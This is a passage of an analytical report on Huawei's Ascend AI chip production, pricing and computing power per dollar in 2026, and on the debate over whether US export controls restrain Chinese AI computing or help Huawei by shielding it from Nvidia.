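| A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output | 2.3 million | 38% |
| A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output | 4.6 million | 19% |

Measured by peak arithmetic speed, Ascend chips replace between a fifth and a half of the computing that China would have bought from Nvidia in 2026 without export controls. The upper end is probably too high, because demand for AI chips has grown quickly since 2025 and Chinese companies would probably have spent more than $30 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2026. But Nvidia's supply is also limited, so it could have met all of China's demand only by selling less elsewhere.

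Other Chinese designers make up some of the remainder. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing that China produces, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's share appears smaller when measured by revenue. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* in Tom's Hardware, and Huawei's expected $12 billion is 57% of that. If its rivals deliver as much computing per dollar as Huawei does, the national total would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

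## Buyers, prices and the argument over export controls

Chinese companies buy Ascend chips because they can't get Nvidia's best ones, because their government wants them to buy Chinese chips, and because the US or Chinese government could cut off the remaining foreign supply. Whether Ascend chips are good value depends on the price of the Nvidia chips they can get.

### Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong warehouses

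American rules keep the B300 and Rubin out of China, but in January 2026 the United States began considering exports of the older H200 case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, so the halt should cover it too.

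The Chinese government had already restricted these imports. In early November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large shipments to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong together had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

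The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. At an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in that quarter. They must have accumulated over a longer period, unless the count includes chips that Nvidia had not yet sold. But even a stockpile half that size would be strong evidence that Chinese policy, as well as the American controls, pushes buyers towards Ascend.

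### Rented chips and the budgets for 2027

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that these rented chips supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that since 19 November new American rules have required data centres outside the United States to have a licence to provide Chinese customers with significant computing power.

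Before the rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this rented capacity to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That growth would have been about twice the computing power of the Ascends made in 2026, so Huawei can't replace that much in a year.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). This spending won't bring more chips right away. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek already wait more than a year for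 the latest chips. He expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from their larger rivals.

Washington can't stop Huawei from delivering a finished Ascend to a Chinese customer, so in that respect Ascends are a more secure choice than Nvidia's chips. But Huawei still depends on foreign memory and ASML's scanners, so a foreign decision can still delay its chips or raise their price. Large buyers can reduce that risk by spreading their orders across suppliers. ByteDance buys more from Huawei than from any other Chinese supplier, but it also buys from Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, which doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips in 2026.

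### Ascend prices in 2026

New chips usually make older ones cheaper. In 2026 the price of the old 910C went up. The prices below come from Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), whose sources gave the 950DT's earlier price only as a percentage:

| Chip | Earlier price (yuan) | September 2026 (yuan) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | about 90,000 in January | over 110,000 | about 22% |
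| 950PR | about 60,000 in January | over 80,000 | about 33% |
| 950DT | about 167,000 to 208,000 in July | over 250,000 | 20% to 50% |

Bloomberg reported the same month that the price of the 950DT had risen 60% in three months, to 250,000 yuan (about $37,300). That implies a price of about 156,000 yuan ($23,300) in June. The two accounts are compatible if the price was already rising between June and July. Epoch AI's assumption of $20,000 was therefore close to the price before the summer.

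Huawei told customers to expect a price of 250,000 yuan for a chip it had not yet released. That price is for a whole card, which includes other components besides the chip package, and large customers may have negotiated a lower one. If the buyer of the first 950DT cluster paid 250,000 yuan per card, its 1 billion yuan would cover at most 4,000 chips, instead of the 7,500 implied by Epoch AI's price. At 250,000 yuan each, DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion.

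Reuters' sources attribute the price rise to the cost of HBM bought through unofficial channels. The broker's price reported in November, $4,000 a stack, supports this explanation. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $14,600 more than a year earlier, and the chip's price rose by about $14,000 between June and September. The periods differ, so the close match is partly luck. Among other Chinese designers, Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30% in two months, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases.

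### Computing power and bandwidth per dollar

Epoch AI compares the 950DT with a B300 at roughly $40,000. In trillions of 4-bit operations per second for each dollar:

- B300: 13,500 / $40,000 ≈ 0.34
- 950DT at $20,000: 2,000 / $20,000 = 0.10
- 950DT at $37,255: 2,000 / $37,255 ≈ 0.054

The B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar as the 950DT at the 950DT's assumed price, and 6.3 times as much at its higher reported price. On memory bandwidth, which matters for decode, the two chips tie at the assumed price, with 0.2 gigabytes a second per dollar each. At the reported price the 950DT gives 0.107, so the B300 gives 1.9 times as much.

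But a Chinese company can't legally buy a B300 for $40,000. A better guide to its options is a university purchase from October, in which two H200 cards cost 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is about $65,200 at the same exchange rate. The next table shows what $1,000 buys:

| Chip and price | 8-bit (trillion operations/s) | 4-bit (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
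|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, $16,400 | 92 (integer) | – | 195 |
| 950PR, $11,900 | 84 | 168 | 134 |
| 950DT, $37,300 | 27 | 54 | 107 |
| H200 in China, $65,200 | 30 | – | 74 |
| B300 outside China, $40,000 | 113 | 338 | 200 |

At these prices, the 950DT provides 46% more bandwidth per dollar than the H200 and only slightly less 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. Trade restrictions have made the Ascend chip competitive on price in China, though it would be poor value elsewhere.

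This result depends heavily on the H200's price. Tencent and ByteDance would surely pay less per chip than a university that orders two. If they paid half as much, the H200 would give 1.4 times the bandwidth and 2.3 times the 8-bit arithmetic of the 950DT per dollar. Prices were also changing quickly. By late October a mainland seller was asking about three times as much for an eight-chip H200 server as a year earlier, although EconoTimes could not confirm a sale.

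The 910C is the best value in the table and nearly matches the B300 on bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei built it largely from stockpiled foreign parts, and by August buyers could no longer get it. The 950PR is also cheap, but its memory is slow. If its price is for the Atlas 350 card, which has lower ratings, its 4-bit computing per dollar is about a fifth lower.

Electricity adds little to the comparison. It takes 6.75 950DTs to match the 4-bit rate of one B300. If each draws 600 watts, like the Atlas 350, they need 2.65 kilowatts more than the B300's 1.4. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power costs:

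2.65 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $1,860 a year

The 950DTs cost about $211,000 more to buy, so the extra electricity, at $7,400 over four years, would be a minor expense. Matching the B300's bandwidth takes only two 950DTs, which would draw slightly less power than the B300. These estimates leave out cooling and networks, and the 950DT may need more than 600 watts.

The prices also exclude the cost of switching software. A company that already runs its models on CUDA has to pay engineers to adapt them to Ascend, and may then get less performance from each chip.

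### The evidence that controls hold China back

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's small output and rising prices. With customers waiting and paying more, Huawei would make more chips if it could. It can't, mainly because it lacks memory, which the controls restrict.

Chinese executives have described the effect of losing rented chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to computing could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Executives have little reason to exaggerate such problems to investors, though neither statement measures how much worse the models will be.

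Critics answer that restricted chips get through anyway. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If all of them were in racks like the NVL72, which draws 145 kilowatts, they would equal about 1.9 million H100s. If they were all H100s in ordinary servers, drawing an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, there would be about 1.1 million. Either total exceeds Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

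Public evidence supports only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Legitimate trade explains part of the gap, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices of servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia are stronger evidence, averaging $350,000 to $450,000, which is what AI servers cost. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, drawing 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's private data.

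Smuggling on this scale would mean the ban on Nvidia's chips has worked much less well than its supporters hoped. It would not weaken the evidence that controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit Huawei's own production. Supporters can also reply that the rules should be enforced better. After the November rules, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order.

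### The evidence that controls help Huawei

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In his view, controls remove Huawei's strongest competitor in China, so Chinese customers pay for Huawei's research and write software for Ascend. Huawei could later use both to compete with Nvidia abroad.

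Much of this has begun to happen. Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, while Huang says it had 95% before the controls. Huawei's revenue from AI chips is rising quickly, and DeepSeek now publishes tools for Ascend as well as Nvidia's chips. Analysts told Kok and colleagues that the November rules would probably make home-grown chips a priority for companies that once saw them as a backup.

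Nvidia has a financial interest in the argument, although that doesn't make it wrong. The company may press it less in future. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first chair, as saying in November that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The board has set up a committee to oversee export compliance. Huang left earlier that month and returned as chief executive on 23 November.

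The main weakness of the protected-market argument, for now, is that Huawei already sells what it can make, so more demand mostly raises the price. Some of the extra money goes to memory dealers, so Huawei can't spend it on research. Demand should matter more after 2027, if Chinese memory becomes plentiful and Huawei has to find buyers for several times as many chips. The software gains can come before then, because developers can improve CANN with the Ascends they already have.

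Nvidia also probably couldn't win the market back even if Washington let it try. China's government kept 600,000 H200s off the mainland while its own companies were short of computing power, so it seems willing to accept a serious shortage to protect domestic suppliers. Huang's supporters can reply that the controls made Beijing cautious, and that it would have tolerated dependence on Nvidia if American supply had been reliable. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, similarly says that China can't depend on the goodwill of American executives.

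Nobody can observe what would have happened in China without the controls, so this part of the dispute may never be settled. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 three years before the United States restricted Nvidia's accelerators, which gives some support to defenders of the controls. The controls didn't create Huawei's ambition to make AI chips, but they did bring it many customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia.

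The protected-market argument also applies much better to finished chips than to parts and machines, because a US ban on Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on Korean memory deprives it of a supplier. It is therefore consistent to favour selling H200s to China while keeping HBM and lithography machines out. However, the memory ban also protects CXMT, whose HBM3E would struggle against Korean memory in an open market. If CXMT's yields rise as quickly as some analysts expect, the ban will have helped it get through its most expensive years.

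### Restricting the manufacturing process alone

Huawei's experience suggests that controls on EUV machines would not have kept its output this low without the controls on memory. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited memory. Those chips would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output.

SMIC might not have managed that many. At the pessimistic estimate of five working 910Cs per wafer, its 60,000 advanced wafers a month would give:

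60,000 × 12 × 5 = 3.6 million packages a year

That is 12% of Nvidia's output, more than three times the estimated 3.8%, but it would leave no advanced wafers for phones or other chip designers. These are rough upper limits, because Huawei would also need enough packaging capacity and customers.

Limiting the manufacturing process doesn't cap a chip's performance, since a designer can use more silicon, as Huawei did in the 910C. The American rules on finished chips avoid this problem by measuring total performance, but that measure leaves out memory, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20.

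Lithography still matters, and will probably matter more. Huawei gets less computing than Nvidia from each gigabyte of scarce memory, partly because of SMIC's lower density and yields. Epoch AI expects weak chips to start replacing memory supply as Huawei's main constraint by 2028. The memory controls have limited output sooner than the lithography controls, but China may also escape them first, because CXMT is already starting to make HBM3E and Chinese EUV machines are still many years away.

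The memory controls would have worked even faster with less warning, because Chinese buyers used the four weeks before the deadline to stockpile Samsung's HBM.
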